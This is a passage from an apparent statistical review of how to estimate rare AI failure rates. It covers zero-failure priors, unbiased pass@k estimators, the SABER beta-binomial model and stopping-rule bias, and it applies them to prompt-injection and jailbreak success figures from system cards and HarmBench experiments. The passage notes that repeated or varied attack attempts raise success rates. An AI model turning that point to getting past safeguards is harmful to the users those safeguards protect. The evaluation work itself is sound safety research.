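The comparison with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, has even less evidence behind it. With auto mode on, an attempt succeeded against that model in 1 of 129 scenarios. The upper limit for that result is about 3.6%, and a difference of one scenario is no evidence that the two models' failure rates differ. The card has much stronger evidence that the safeguards work, since Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, failed in 71 scenarios without them and in none with auto mode on.

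All four summaries also assume that the 129 scenarios represent the cases that matter. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that such bounds hold only under assumptions about modelling and about transfer to new settings, which audits do not test. The summaries could overstate the real failure rate, because Anthropic describes its attackers as having more attempts and more knowledge of the target than real ones usually do. They could also understate it, because real attackers may invent methods that the 129 scenarios do not contain.

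### Which prior suits a result of zero?

After 0 failures, the likelihood is (1 − p)^n. It makes failure rates far above 1/n implausible but is nearly flat below 1/n, so only the prior can distinguish a rate of 0.1/n from one of 0.001/n. Under a Beta(a, b) prior with small a and b, the posterior mean is close to a/n, so doubling a doubles the estimate. Kerman writes that in this case "the prior must provide all the evidence to the contrary", that is, evidence that the rate is above zero.

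Statisticians disagree about the right value of a. Kerman says that *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) criticized values below 1 because they let the prior affect the posterior too much. This objection applies to both the Haldane and Jeffreys priors, since both densities are infinite at p = 0.

The same three statisticians support the uniform prior in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009). They show that the rule of three comes from the exact one-sided confidence limit, and that no other popular non-Bayesian method leads to it. Among the usual noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with it. In safety engineering, Werling and colleagues call the uniform-prior estimate a common approach.

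Kerman rejects this argument. He considers the rule of three a convention people agree on in advance, not something they can infer from the data. He also thinks the uniform prior is "conservative" only because it pulls every estimate towards 50%. He instead proposes a Beta(1/3, 1/3) prior, which he calls neutral because it puts the posterior median close to the raw proportion whenever there is at least one failure and one pass.

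After no failures in n trials, when n is large, the neutral prior gives a 90% probability that the true rate is below 1/n, compared with 63% for the uniform prior. For the 129 scenarios, the upper 95% posterior limit is 1.1% with the neutral prior, 1.5% with the Jeffreys prior and 2.3% with the uniform prior. Kerman's criterion does not directly support his prior here, because no prior can centre the posterior on a raw proportion of zero. He concedes that confident statements after zero events require an informative prior.

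The rule of three gives a limit for the underlying rate, but Tuyl and colleagues note that it is commonly misused to claim, with 95% confidence, that a second experiment of the same size will have at most 3 events. The actual count varies around its expected value. With a uniform prior and large n, the chance of at most m events in the second experiment is 1 − (1/2)^(m+1). This is 93.75% for m = 3 and 96.9% for m = 4, so they propose a "Rule of Four" for counts.

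#### Using outside information

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue against all the default priors. They point out that these priors give conflicting answers where testers need guidance, and that symmetric priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, even though nobody believes a rare event has an even chance of having such a high rate.

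Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction to it, while the old agent caused one in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits these conditions, and the data from the 167 patients lower its mean to 0.022%.

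This answer is less secure than it appears, because a prior mean and one percentile do not settle the value of a. Kerman studied a nearly identical case, with a prior mean of 0.143% and a 95th percentile five times as high, and found two Beta distributions that fit, Beta(0.042, 29.38) and Beta(0.224, 156.4). After 167 patients with no reaction, their posterior means would be 0.02% and 0.07%, so two analysts with the same stated beliefs could differ by a factor of three.

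Allowing rates above 50% also has little effect on the estimate. For Anthropic's browser test, a natural upper bound on p is 8.5%, the share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded without safeguards. After 129 scenarios with no successful attacks, a prior that is uniform from 0 to 8.5% and zero above that gives a posterior mean of 0.76%, the same as a uniform prior from 0 to 100%, because the data rule out the higher rates anyway. Outside information changes the estimate only if it concerns rates near or below 1/n.

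Winkler and colleagues make a stronger case against choosing a high estimate for safety's sake. They describe a newborn girl who was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate is set at the rule of three's upper limit, her chance of having the disorder is about 2%, whereas a raw rate of zero makes it certain. With a prior based on medical experts' advice, they calculate 5.3%. The upper limit looks cautious about the test but understates the danger to the patient. Similarly, if an AI monitor had never raised a false alarm, analysts who used an upper limit on its false-alarm rate to judge its first alarm would understate the danger.

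#### A separate probability for "never fails"

Every Beta prior with positive a and b gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly 0. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) explains that, under a uniform prior, a product that has passed every test so far, however many, still has a near-zero probability of passing all future tests if there are enough of them. The paper says experimental scientists would balk at this.

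The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, which differs from the prior that bears his name. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, reconstruct it. The analyst gives probability 1/2 to "this never fails" and spreads the other half uniformly over all rates. A clean run of n trials is certain under the first hypothesis and has probability 1/(n + 1) under the second. After the run, the probability of "never fails" is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the probability that the next trial fails is

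1/(n + 2) × 1/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)².

After n trials with no failures, the uniform prior alone gives an estimated failure rate of 1/(n + 2). For 129 scenarios with no successful attack, Haldane's rule lowers the estimate from 0.76% to 0.006% and gives a 99.2% probability that no such attack would ever succeed.

That confidence comes mostly from the starting probability of 1/2. If the analyst starts with a 1% probability of "never fails", the same data raise it to 57%, and the estimated failure rate is 0.33%. A low starting probability seems more reasonable because the same safeguards let one attack through with Opus 4.8.

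Haldane's rule can still reduce bias. With 20 trials and a true failure rate of 1%, its estimates average 1.9%, compared with 3.3% for the Jeffreys prior and 5.5% for the uniform prior. Its average is lower because it gives an estimate of 0.2% when no failures are seen. This happens in 82% of evaluations, so most individual estimates are one-fifth of the true rate.

In *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), who had favoured the plain uniform prior, suggest their own way to add a point mass at zero. They trace the idea to work by Jeffreys more than a century ago. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) finds the maximum likelihood, uniform and Jeffreys estimates all unsatisfactory when every trial has the same outcome, and argues that a single predictive probability does not convey the uncertainty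 about the underlying rate. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) found no acceptable classical solution for detectors that record zero counts and turned to Bayesian priors, including one based on maximum entropy.

Software engineers use a more conservative version of the point mass. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs, such as the probability that a program has no faults, and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares this method with ordinary Beta priors. A single failure proves that the program has a fault, which eliminates the point mass. After that, under some stated beliefs, no amount of failure-free operation can show the required reliability, whereas under a Beta prior a long enough run without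 failures always can.

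## Can the chance of at least one failure in many attempts be estimated without bias?

The chance of at least one failure in M attempts can be estimated without bias if M is no larger than the number of trials, n. In that case, a formula that AI researchers already use is unbiased, and it equals the posterior mean under a prior chosen for this purpose. If M is larger than n, no unbiased estimate exists, and evaluators have to rely on a model of how failure rates differ between prompts.

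The M-attempt failure probability is the chance of at least one failure in M attempts. For independent attempts with the same failure rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^M. At a failure rate of 1%, this is 4.9% for 5 attempts, 18% for 20 and 63% for 100.

Evaluators report the chance of at least one failure in many attempts because attackers can try again. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) that attacks which often fail on the first attempt can approach a 100% success rate with repetition, and that some AI systems handle billions of interactions a day. Ranking attacks by their one-attempt success rate can also give the wrong order for repeated attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues ran two automated attack programs against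 OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The program that succeeded less often with one attempt had the higher success rate by the 15th attempt.

### Why the obvious estimate is too low

Putting the raw proportion k/n into the formula gives the plug-in estimate 1 − (1 − k/n)^M, which is too low on average even though k/n is an unbiased estimate of p. After 1 failure in 20 trials, the plug-in estimate for five attempts is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%.

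The plug-in estimate is too low on average because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^M rises steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose M is 5, and half of all evaluations gave a raw proportion of 0% and half gave 10%. The average proportion would be 5%, for which the curve gives 22.6%. But the two plug-in estimates would be 0% and 41.0%, which average 20.5%. In general, when a curve bends downwards, the average of its values at different points is below its value at the average of those points (Jensen's inequality).

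The size of the bias is roughly half the curve's second derivative times the variance of k/n, which gives

−M(M − 1) p (1 − p)^(M−1) / (2n).

When failures are rare enough that Mp is small, the plug-in estimate is too low by a fraction of about (M − 1)/(2n). With five times as many trials as attempts, the error is still nearly 10%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found the same underestimate in simulations, and it did not fully disappear even with more than five times as many samples as attempts. They were measuring how often a model writes a working program, so they warned that results could seem better with more samples. The error is more worrying in a safety test, because running fewer trials makes the system look safer.

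At a true failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts is 18.2%. The plug-in estimate of this chance averages 16.7% with 100 trials, but with 20 trials it averages 12.1%, a third too low.

### A prior for M attempts

A prior that removes the first-order bias in estimating p does not remove it for a curved function of p, because the posterior mean depends on the scale. In a linear regression example from Sakai and colleagues, the prior that makes the estimated variance exactly unbiased leaves a bias in the estimated quantiles of a new observation. They recommend choosing the prior to suit the quantity of interest.

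The general rule for a function φ = g(p) is a prior proportional to I(p)/|g'(p)|, which follows from a change of variable. A small change in p changes φ by g'(p) times as much, so the Fisher information about φ is I(p)/g'(p)². The prior density for φ that removes the first-order bias of its posterior mean is proportional to this information. Multiplying by |g'(p)| converts it to a density for p, which gives I(p)/|g'(p)|.

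For M attempts, g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^M and g'(p) = M(1 − p)^(M−1). The constant M does not matter. Dividing the information 1/(p(1 − p)) by (1 − p)^(M−1) gives the prior

p^(−1) (1 − p)^(−M).

With M = 1, this is the Haldane prior. Each further attempt adds a factor of 1/(1 − p), which cancels one pass in the data, so the prior for five attempts cancels four passes.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) gives the posterior Beta(k, n − k − M + 1). The next step is to average (1 − p)^M, the chance that all M attempts pass, over this posterior. For any Beta(a, b), that average is

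b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × ... × (b + M − 1)/(a + b + M − 1).

Each factor is the probability that the next attempt passes, given that all the earlier ones did. With a = k and b = n − k − M + 1, the numerators run from n − k − M + 1 up to n − k, and the denominators from n − M + 1 up to n. Their ratio is C(n − k, M)/C(n, M), where C(n, M) is the number of ways to choose M items from n. The posterior mean of the M-attempt failure probability is therefore

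1 − C(n − k, M) / C(n, M).

This is the "pass@k" estimator of Chen and colleagues, except that they count successes and use k for the number of attempts. They derived it by counting, without a prior. If M of the n trials are picked at random without replacement, the chance that all of them are passes is C(n − k, M)/C(n, M). Any M different trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^M, so the ratio averages exactly (1 − p)^M over repeated evaluations. The general rule is guaranteed only to remove the first-order bias, but here it removes all of it.

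The counting argument also shows why the plug-in estimate is biased. The plug-in estimate is the chance of finding at least one failure when the M trials are drawn with replacement. The same pass can then be drawn more than once, which lowers the chance of finding a failure. With 1 failure in 20 trials, five draws without replacement include the failure with probability 5/20, or 25%, compared with 22.6% for five draws with replacement.

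The table compares five estimates, each made from 20 trials, of the chance of at least one failure in five attempts. The last column shows each estimate's average over repeated evaluations when the true failure rate is 1%, which makes the correct value 4.9%.

| Estimate for 5 attempts | After 0 failures | After 1 failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, 1 − (1 − k/n)^5 | 0% | 22.6% | 4.4% |
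| Posterior mean, prior for 5 attempts | 0% | 25.0% | 4.9% |
| Posterior mean, Haldane prior | 0% | 20.8% | 4.1% |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior | 10.4% | 28.7% | 14.0% |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 19.2% | 35.4% | 22.4% |

The Haldane prior does worse than the plug-in estimate because Jensen's inequality applies twice, once to the scatter of k/n between evaluations and once to the spread of the posterior. After 1 failure, the Jeffreys estimate is close to the unbiased one, but evaluations with no failures raise its average to nearly three times the correct value.

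The posterior under the new prior is improper when no trials fail or when fewer than M trials pass. Meng and Zaslavsky's convention puts all the probability on p = 0 in the first case, and extending it to the second case puts all the probability on p = 1. The resulting estimates of 0% and 100% match the counting formula. The prior also depends on M, so estimates for 5 and 10 attempts come from different posteriors.

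#### The price in variance

After exactly 1 failure in n trials, the unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one failure in M attempts is M/n. With 20 trials and 20 attempts, the estimate is 100%, although a system that failed once in 20 trials could easily pass the next 20. After 0 failures, the estimate is 0%. When M = n, 0% and 100% are the only possible estimates.

When the true failure rate is 1%, this all-or-nothing estimate has a standard deviation of 38.6 percentage points. The plug-in estimate is biased, but its root mean squared error is 26.5 points, so it is more accurate for a single prompt.

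The unbiased estimate becomes more accurate than the plug-in estimate when results are averaged over many prompts. With 100 prompts, 20 trials of each and a true rate of 1% throughout, the error of the unbiased estimate falls to 3.9 points. The plug-in estimate still has a bias of about 6 points and a total error of 6.6. The average of the unbiased estimates also stays unbiased for the average M-attempt failure probability, even if every prompt has a different failure rate. This makes the formula well suited to benchmarks with many prompts and at least M trials of each. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use it this way for jailbreak success rates, with many more trials of each prompt than the number of attempts they report on.

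The trials have to be repeated attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluators who apply the formula to the test cases that a single program passes or fails. Those test cases all check one attempt, so they don't show how a second attempt would turn out.

### No unbiased estimate beyond n attempts

The formula needs at least M trials, and no cleverer formula can avoid this requirement. Let T(k) be any estimate based on the number of failures k. Its average over repeated evaluations is

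Σ T(k) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to n.

Every term is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the sum has degree at most n. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^M, is a polynomial of degree M. An unbiased estimate would make the two equal at every p between 0 and 1. Polynomials that agree at infinitely many points have the same coefficients and therefore the same degree, so no unbiased estimate exists if M is larger than n. Using the order of the failures as well as their number does not help, because the probability of each sequence is also a polynomial of degree n.

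This is part of a theorem that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1950. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Unbiased estimator*, a function of p has an unbiased estimate from n pass/fail trials if and only if it is a polynomial of degree at most n, and each such polynomial has only one unbiased estimate based on k. Chen and colleagues' formula is therefore the only unbiased choice when M is at most n.

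The bias-removing prior also fails once M exceeds n. The second parameter of its posterior, n − k − M + 1, is then zero or negative for every possible k, so the posterior is always improper.

The theorem assumes that testers fix the number of trials in advance. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* shows that an unbiased estimate exists for every M if testers instead continue until they have seen a set number of failures. But such a test has no maximum length, and at a failure rate of 1% it takes 100 trials on average to see the first failure.

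With a fixed number of trials, the estimate can depend mostly on the choice of prior. Suppose testers see 0 failures in 20 trials and want the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts. The plug-in estimate is 0%, the Jeffreys posterior mean is 86% and the uniform posterior mean is 98%. The trials can't show which estimate is closest to the truth, because 20 clean trials are likely whether the failure rate is 0.01% or 1%, and the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is about 10% at the lower rate and almost 100% at the higher one.

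### Why pooling prompts does not help

A benchmark with 100 prompts and 20 trials of each has 2,000 trials in total. Pooling them to estimate the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts would work if every prompt had the same failure rate, but published results suggest that rates differ widely.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also reports the chance that a prompt injection attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts, measured on a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan and others. The table compares three models' results with those expected if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

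| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, reported | 15 identical, independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

All three reported values are lower than the simple formula predicts. Rounding does not explain this, even for Opus 5, because the formula would still give 2.2% for a one-attempt rate of 0.15%.

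Differences between targets do explain it. If some are easy to attack and others hard, the easy ones account for most of the successes, but repeated successes against the same target add nothing to the chance of at least one, and the hard targets are still hard on the fifteenth attempt. This is Jensen's inequality again, applied to the spread of true failure rates instead of the noise in their estimates. The formula therefore gives too high a value with a pooled rate, whereas it gives too low a value with each prompt's own raw rate.

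The spread also affects comparisons between models. Sol's failure rate is about 15 times that of Opus 5 with one attempt but 10 times with 15 attempts. Comparisons with Sol are also complicated because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested other companies' models on public services that may include some.

The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic selected because they worked well across models. The differences could therefore lie in the scenarios, the attacks or both. Anthropic's card does not explain how the 15-attempt values were calculated. The browser test in the same card shows a similar pattern. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt were independent and had that chance of success, ten attempts would break 32% of scenarios, but the actual figure was 8.5%.

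Whether the pooled rate is the right one depends on how the attacker chooses requests. Feng and colleagues distinguish an attacker who repeats one harmful request from one who picks a new request at random for each attempt. The pooled rate is correct for the second attacker because differences between requests average out. In one of their experiments, the fitted distribution of success rates implies that at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 80% of the time if each used a new request, and about 50% of the time if all used the same one.

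### Fitting a distribution across prompts

To estimate the chance of at least one failure in more attempts than the number of trials run per prompt, evaluators can model how failure rates vary across prompts. Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, assumes that these rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution. This distribution resembles a prior, but it describes real differences between prompts, and SABER estimates a and b from the data for all the prompts together.

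SABER counts the failures k in n trials of each prompt. For any a and b, averaging the binomial probability of a particular count over the Beta distribution gives that count's probability under the beta-binomial distribution. SABER chooses the a and b that make all the observed counts most probable. Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the raw proportions k/n would be simpler, but it would treat 0 failures in 10 trials as a known failure rate of 0%.

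The remaining step uses the same average of (1 − p)^M as before. For large M, the expected share of prompts that survive M attempts is approximately

constant × M^(−a).

A tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the surviving share by 10^(−a). If a is 0.37, as in one experiment, the share falls to 43% of its previous value. The exponent a depends on how many prompts have failure rates close to zero, because those prompts survive longest. Feng and colleagues prefer to predict the share that survives M attempts by multiplying the observed share that survived n attempts by (n/M)^a, so a is the only fitted value they need.

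The researchers tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, using all 12 combinations of three attack programs, two target models and two automated judges. For each combination, they ran every request 10,000 times to establish the true success rates. They then drew 100 of those runs per request and used them to predict the rate of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. They repeated each prediction five times with different draws.

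SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A baseline that put each request's raw success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^1000 was off by 12.04 points. The baseline did badly because it predicts zero risk for any request with no successes in 100 runs. A request with a true success rate of 0.2% per attempt has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 runs, but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

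The method can also predict how many attempts an attacker needs. From 200 runs per request, it predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three of the combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

For testers with a limited budget, the number of prompts matters more than the number of trials per prompt. In Feng and colleagues' simulations with a total of 10,000 trials, the estimate of a was most precise when 1,000 prompts were tried about 10 times each. Kazdan and colleagues had earlier used a beta-binomial fit for the same problem. They suggest giving extra trials to the prompts with the fewest successes, because those prompts determine the result at large M. Their method predicted success rates on jailbreaking, mathematics and programming benchmarks better than a straight line fitted to the logarithms did, and the line sometimes predicted rates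 above 100%.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) adapts their approach to language-model reasoning with a limit on output length. It starts from a separate prediction of each question's success rate and fits a Beta distribution around it, because questions with the same predicted rate can still have different true rates.

SABER's results are good evidence that a Beta distribution fitted to a set of trials can predict the success rate over ten times as many attempts, but the tests were relatively easy. Neither target was a frontier model, and attacks succeeded on between 72% and 100% of requests within 1,000 attempts. A system with a failure rate near 0.2% would produce far fewer failures to fit the distribution to. SABER's estimates also tended to make the targets look safer than they were. They were too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, by as much as 6 points, and too high in 2.

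### Prompts that never fail

A Beta distribution rules out a failure rate of exactly zero, so SABER's model predicts that every prompt will eventually fail. This prediction is wrong if a filter blocks some prompts every time. Feng and colleagues show that when a share s of prompts can never fail, the M-attempt failure probability levels off at 1 − s. They give a corrected formula with s as an extra parameter, but they use the plain Beta model in their experiments.

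Kazdan and colleagues' checks only partly support the Beta model. The distribution fitted acceptably in 9 of the 12 combinations, and they attribute the other three results to borderline statistics or to too many requests with success rates near 0% or 100%. They also point out that even unlimited trials of every prompt would not guarantee a correct prediction, because the true failure rates may not follow a Beta distribution.

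The published results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on this assumption. The reported chance of at least one failure is 3.1% in one attempt and 20.0% in 15. If failure rates vary between targets and the attempts on each target are independent, two models reproduce both values. In the first, failure rates follow a Beta(0.146, 4.55) distribution. In the second, 22.4% of targets fail at a rate of 13.8% per attempt and the rest never fail. For 1,000 attempts, the first model predicts a 55% chance of at least one failure and the second predicts 22%.

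Testing each target 100 times would help to separate these two models, which predict 37% and 22% for that number of attempts. But it would not show that the surviving targets are safe. If they failed once in 10,000 attempts, the result would be 23%, almost the same as if they never failed. With 100,000 attempts, nearly all of them would fail at least once.

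## What changes when testers stop at the first failure?

When testers stop at the first failure, the raw proportion of failures becomes biased. At a true failure rate of 1%, it averages 4.7%. The earlier results assumed that testers fix the number of trials in advance, but red-teamers often stop once an attack succeeds. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) sets out a procedure in which the attack on each harmful request ends at the first successful jailbreak or when the query budget runs out. The definition of attack success rate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) also allows early stopping. The number of trials is then random and provides information about the failure rate.

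### Running until r failures

Suppose testers continue until they have seen r failures, which takes N trials. The likelihood is p^r (1 − p)^(N−r), as it would be with N fixed, so the maximum likelihood estimate is still r/N. But N now varies, and the last trial is always a failure.

With r = 1, the chance that the first failure comes on trial n is p(1 − p)^(n−1). The average estimate is therefore

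Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1) / n = −p ln(p) / (1 − p),

which is 4.65% when p is 1%. One evaluation in a hundred fails on the first trial and gives an estimate of 100%. Those evaluations alone add one percentage point to the average, which is the whole of the true rate, and all the others push it higher. The typical estimate is much better than the average. Half of all evaluations end within 69 trials, and a failure on trial 69 gives an estimate of 1.4%.

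A test that stops at the rth failure consists of r independent runs, each ending in a failure, so the first-order formulas still hold if each run counts as one observation. The bias of r/N is then about p(1 − p)/r, which is roughly 1/r of the true rate when failures are rare.

The Fisher information follows from a lemma that Sun and Berger (2008) use in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*. The information in a test of random length is the expected number of trials times the information in one trial. Reaching r failures takes r/p trials on average, so the information is

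(r/p) × 1/(p(1 − p)) = r / (p²(1 − p)).

The ordinary Jeffreys prior for this design is the square root, 1/(p√(1 − p)). Multiplying it by the likelihood gives a Beta(r, N − r + 1/2) posterior with mean r/(N + 1/2). The squared Jeffreys prior is 1/(p²(1 − p)). Its posterior is Beta(r − 1, N − r), with mean

(r − 1) / (N − 1).

The table shows what each estimate averages at a true failure rate of 1%.

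| Failures required, r | Average number of trials | Raw proportion, r/N | Jeffreys prior for fixed n | Jeffreys prior for this design | Squared Jeffreys prior for this design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.65% | 5.53% | 4.06% | No posterior mean |
| 2 | 200 | 1.93% | 2.34% | 1.90% | 1% |
| 5 | 500 | 1.25% | 1.37% | 1.24% | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.11% | 1.16% | 1.11% | 1% |

Adapting the ordinary Jeffreys prior to this design barely improves on the raw proportion, r/N. The adapted prior removes half of the first-order bias that a uniform prior would leave, as it does in the fixed design, but the remaining half is about the same as the bias of r/N.

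### Haldane's estimate of 1945

The posterior mean (r − 1)/(N − 1) is exactly unbiased when r is 2 or more. J. B. S. Haldane proved this in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), long before the theory of bias-removing priors.

Testing stops at the rth failure, so the last of the N trials is always a failure. Given N, the other r − 1 failures are equally likely to fall anywhere among the first N − 1 trials, so the chance that the first trial failed is (r − 1)/(N − 1). Because the first trial fails with probability p, (r − 1)/(N − 1) averages to p over all evaluations.

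Haldane wanted the error of an estimate to be in proportion to the rate. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), he gave the example of counting 1,000 blood corpuscles to find the frequency of one type. The count might give 20 ± 1.3%, which is more precise than many purposes require, or 1 ± 0.31%, which does not differ significantly from 2%. Choosing the right sample size in advance requires a rough idea of the frequency.

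Fixing the number of failures solves this problem. According to Lengyel, the standard error of Haldane's estimate is about p√((1 − p)/(r − 2)) for r ≥ 3 failures. When p is small, this is nearly a constant fraction of p for a given r. About 102 failures give a relative error of 10%, whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.01%. However, reaching 102 failures takes about 10,000 trials on average at a 1% failure rate and about a million at 0.01%.

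The design also allows other unbiased estimates, even of the log-odds. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) constructs unbiased estimators of the odds and log-odds by sampling until set numbers of outcomes have occurred. These estimators meet a chosen accuracy target at every p, which is impossible with a fixed sample size.

### Stopping at the very first failure

Haldane's estimate breaks down at r = 1, the case closest to red-teaming practice, because the posterior under the squared Jeffreys prior is then Beta(0, N − 1). This distribution is improper even though the testers have seen a failure.

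An unbiased rule still exists. Let T(n) be the estimate when the first failure comes on trial n. To be unbiased, it must satisfy

Σ T(n) p(1 − p)^(n−1) = p for every p.

Dividing by p leaves a power series in 1 − p that must equal 1 for every p. Its constant term, T(1), must therefore be 1, and every other coefficient must be 0. As Lengyel notes, the only unbiased rule is to report a failure rate of 100% if the first trial fails and 0% otherwise.

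At a true failure rate of 1%, testers who followed this rule would report 0% in 99 out of 100 evaluations, even though they saw the system fail in every one. They would report 0% whether the failure came on the second trial or the ten-thousandth. The rule uses only the first trial, like the wasteful estimator in Kosmidis's review, but no better unbiased estimator exists for this design.

The unbiased rule discards nearly everything the testers learned, but it can still have a lower mean squared error than the biased estimate 1/N. At a true failure rate of 1%, its root mean squared error is 9.9 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for 1/N. Both rules give an estimate of 100% after a failure on the first trial, but 1/N has the larger error because it also gives 50% after a failure on the second. Even so, 1/N is within a factor of three of the true rate in 67% of evaluations, while the unbiased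 rule never is.

The ordinary Jeffreys prior avoids this problem. After a first failure on trial N, it gives a proper posterior, Beta(1, N − 1/2), and the estimated failure rate, 1/(N + 1/2), falls as N increases.

### A cap on the number of attempts

Testers can't wait indefinitely for a failure, so they usually set a cap. Suppose they try each of m prompts until it fails or until they have made c attempts, and suppose every attempt fails independently with the same probability p. Attempt j + 1 takes place only if the first j attempts pass, which has probability (1 − p)^j. Adding these probabilities for j from 0 to c − 1 gives the expected number of attempts per prompt, (1 − (1 − p)^c)/p. By the same lemma, the squared Jeffreys prior is proportional to

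(1 − (1 − p)^c) / (p²(1 − p)).

It removes the first-order bias of the posterior mean as the number of prompts grows.

If c is 1, the numerator is p and the prior is 1/(p(1 − p)), the Haldane prior, as expected because one attempt per prompt fixes the number of trials. As c grows without limit, the numerator approaches 1 and the prior approaches the one for running until a failure. With a finite cap, the prior resembles the Haldane prior at failure rates far below 1/c, where most runs reach the cap, and the uncapped prior at rates far above 1/c, where most runs end in a failure. For a cap of 20 attempts, the transition is around a failure rate of 5%.

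The cap also makes the posterior proper once the testers have seen one failure and one pass on any of the prompts. Suppose they try ten prompts up to 20 times each, and only one fails, on its 11th attempt. That is 1 failure in 191 attempts, or 0.52%. The posterior mean under the capped prior is 0.50%. The uncapped prior would give an improper posterior for the same data.

With many prompts, how testers combine the results matters more than the prior. If the true failure rate is 1% and testers try each of 100 prompts up to 20 times, stopping at the first failure, they will see on average about 18 failures in 1,821 attempts. Dividing total failures by total attempts gives an estimate that averages about 1.005%, so its bias is negligible. Testers could instead compute a separate proportion for each prompt, 1/N if the first failure comes on attempt N and 0 if there is no failure, and then average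 the proportions. That estimate averages 3.4%, and using more prompts does not reduce its bias.

Stopping at the first failure doesn't change the standard attack success rate, the share of prompts that fail within c attempts, because one failure is enough for a prompt to count. This share is an unbiased estimate of the c-attempt failure probability. If testers record when each run ended, they can also estimate the failure probability for any smaller number of attempts without bias. The stopping rule causes problems only when testers use these results to estimate a failure rate per attempt.

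### Should the stopping rule matter at all?

Two testers could record identical logs of 19 passes followed by a failure, even if one had planned to run exactly 20 trials and the other had planned to stop at the first failure.

| Estimate | Planned 20 trials | Planned to stop at the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5% | 5% |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior for the design | 7.1% | 4.9% |
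| Only unbiased estimate based on the totals | 5% | 0% |

The first two rows agree because they depend on the data only through the likelihood. The likelihood is 20p(1 − p)^19 for the first tester, since the single failure could have come on any of the 20 trials, and p(1 − p)^19 for the second. The factor of 20 does not involve p, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized.

Under the likelihood principle, any two experiments that give proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about p and should lead to the same conclusions about it. Jeffreys-type priors violate this principle because they are computed from Fisher information, which averages over results that could have occurred but did not, and the possible results depend on the testing plan.

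The violation can be small. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), written for physicists, uses the example of 10 successes in 100 trials and mentions the Jeffreys prior's dependence on the design as an "amusing sidebar". With 10 failures in 100 trials, the Jeffreys estimate is 10.4% if the number of trials was fixed and 9.95% if testing stopped at the tenth failure. The squared prior gives 10% and 9.1%, respectively.

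The case for ignoring the testers' plan is that p is a property of the system, not of the testers. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) explains mathematically that if the decision to stop depends only on the results so far, the stopping rule contributes a factor of 0 or 1 to the likelihood, and that factor does not contain p. But *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out that a stopping rule is informative if it depends on the parameter other than through the data. For example, a red team might end a test early because the developer has privately warned it that the model is easy to break.

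Significance tests violate the principle too. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) considers 3 successes in 12 trials as evidence that a success rate is below 50%. The p-value is 0.073 if the number of trials was fixed and 0.033 if the experimenter stopped at the third success, so the result is significant at the usual 5% level only under the second design.

#### Replies from objective Bayesians

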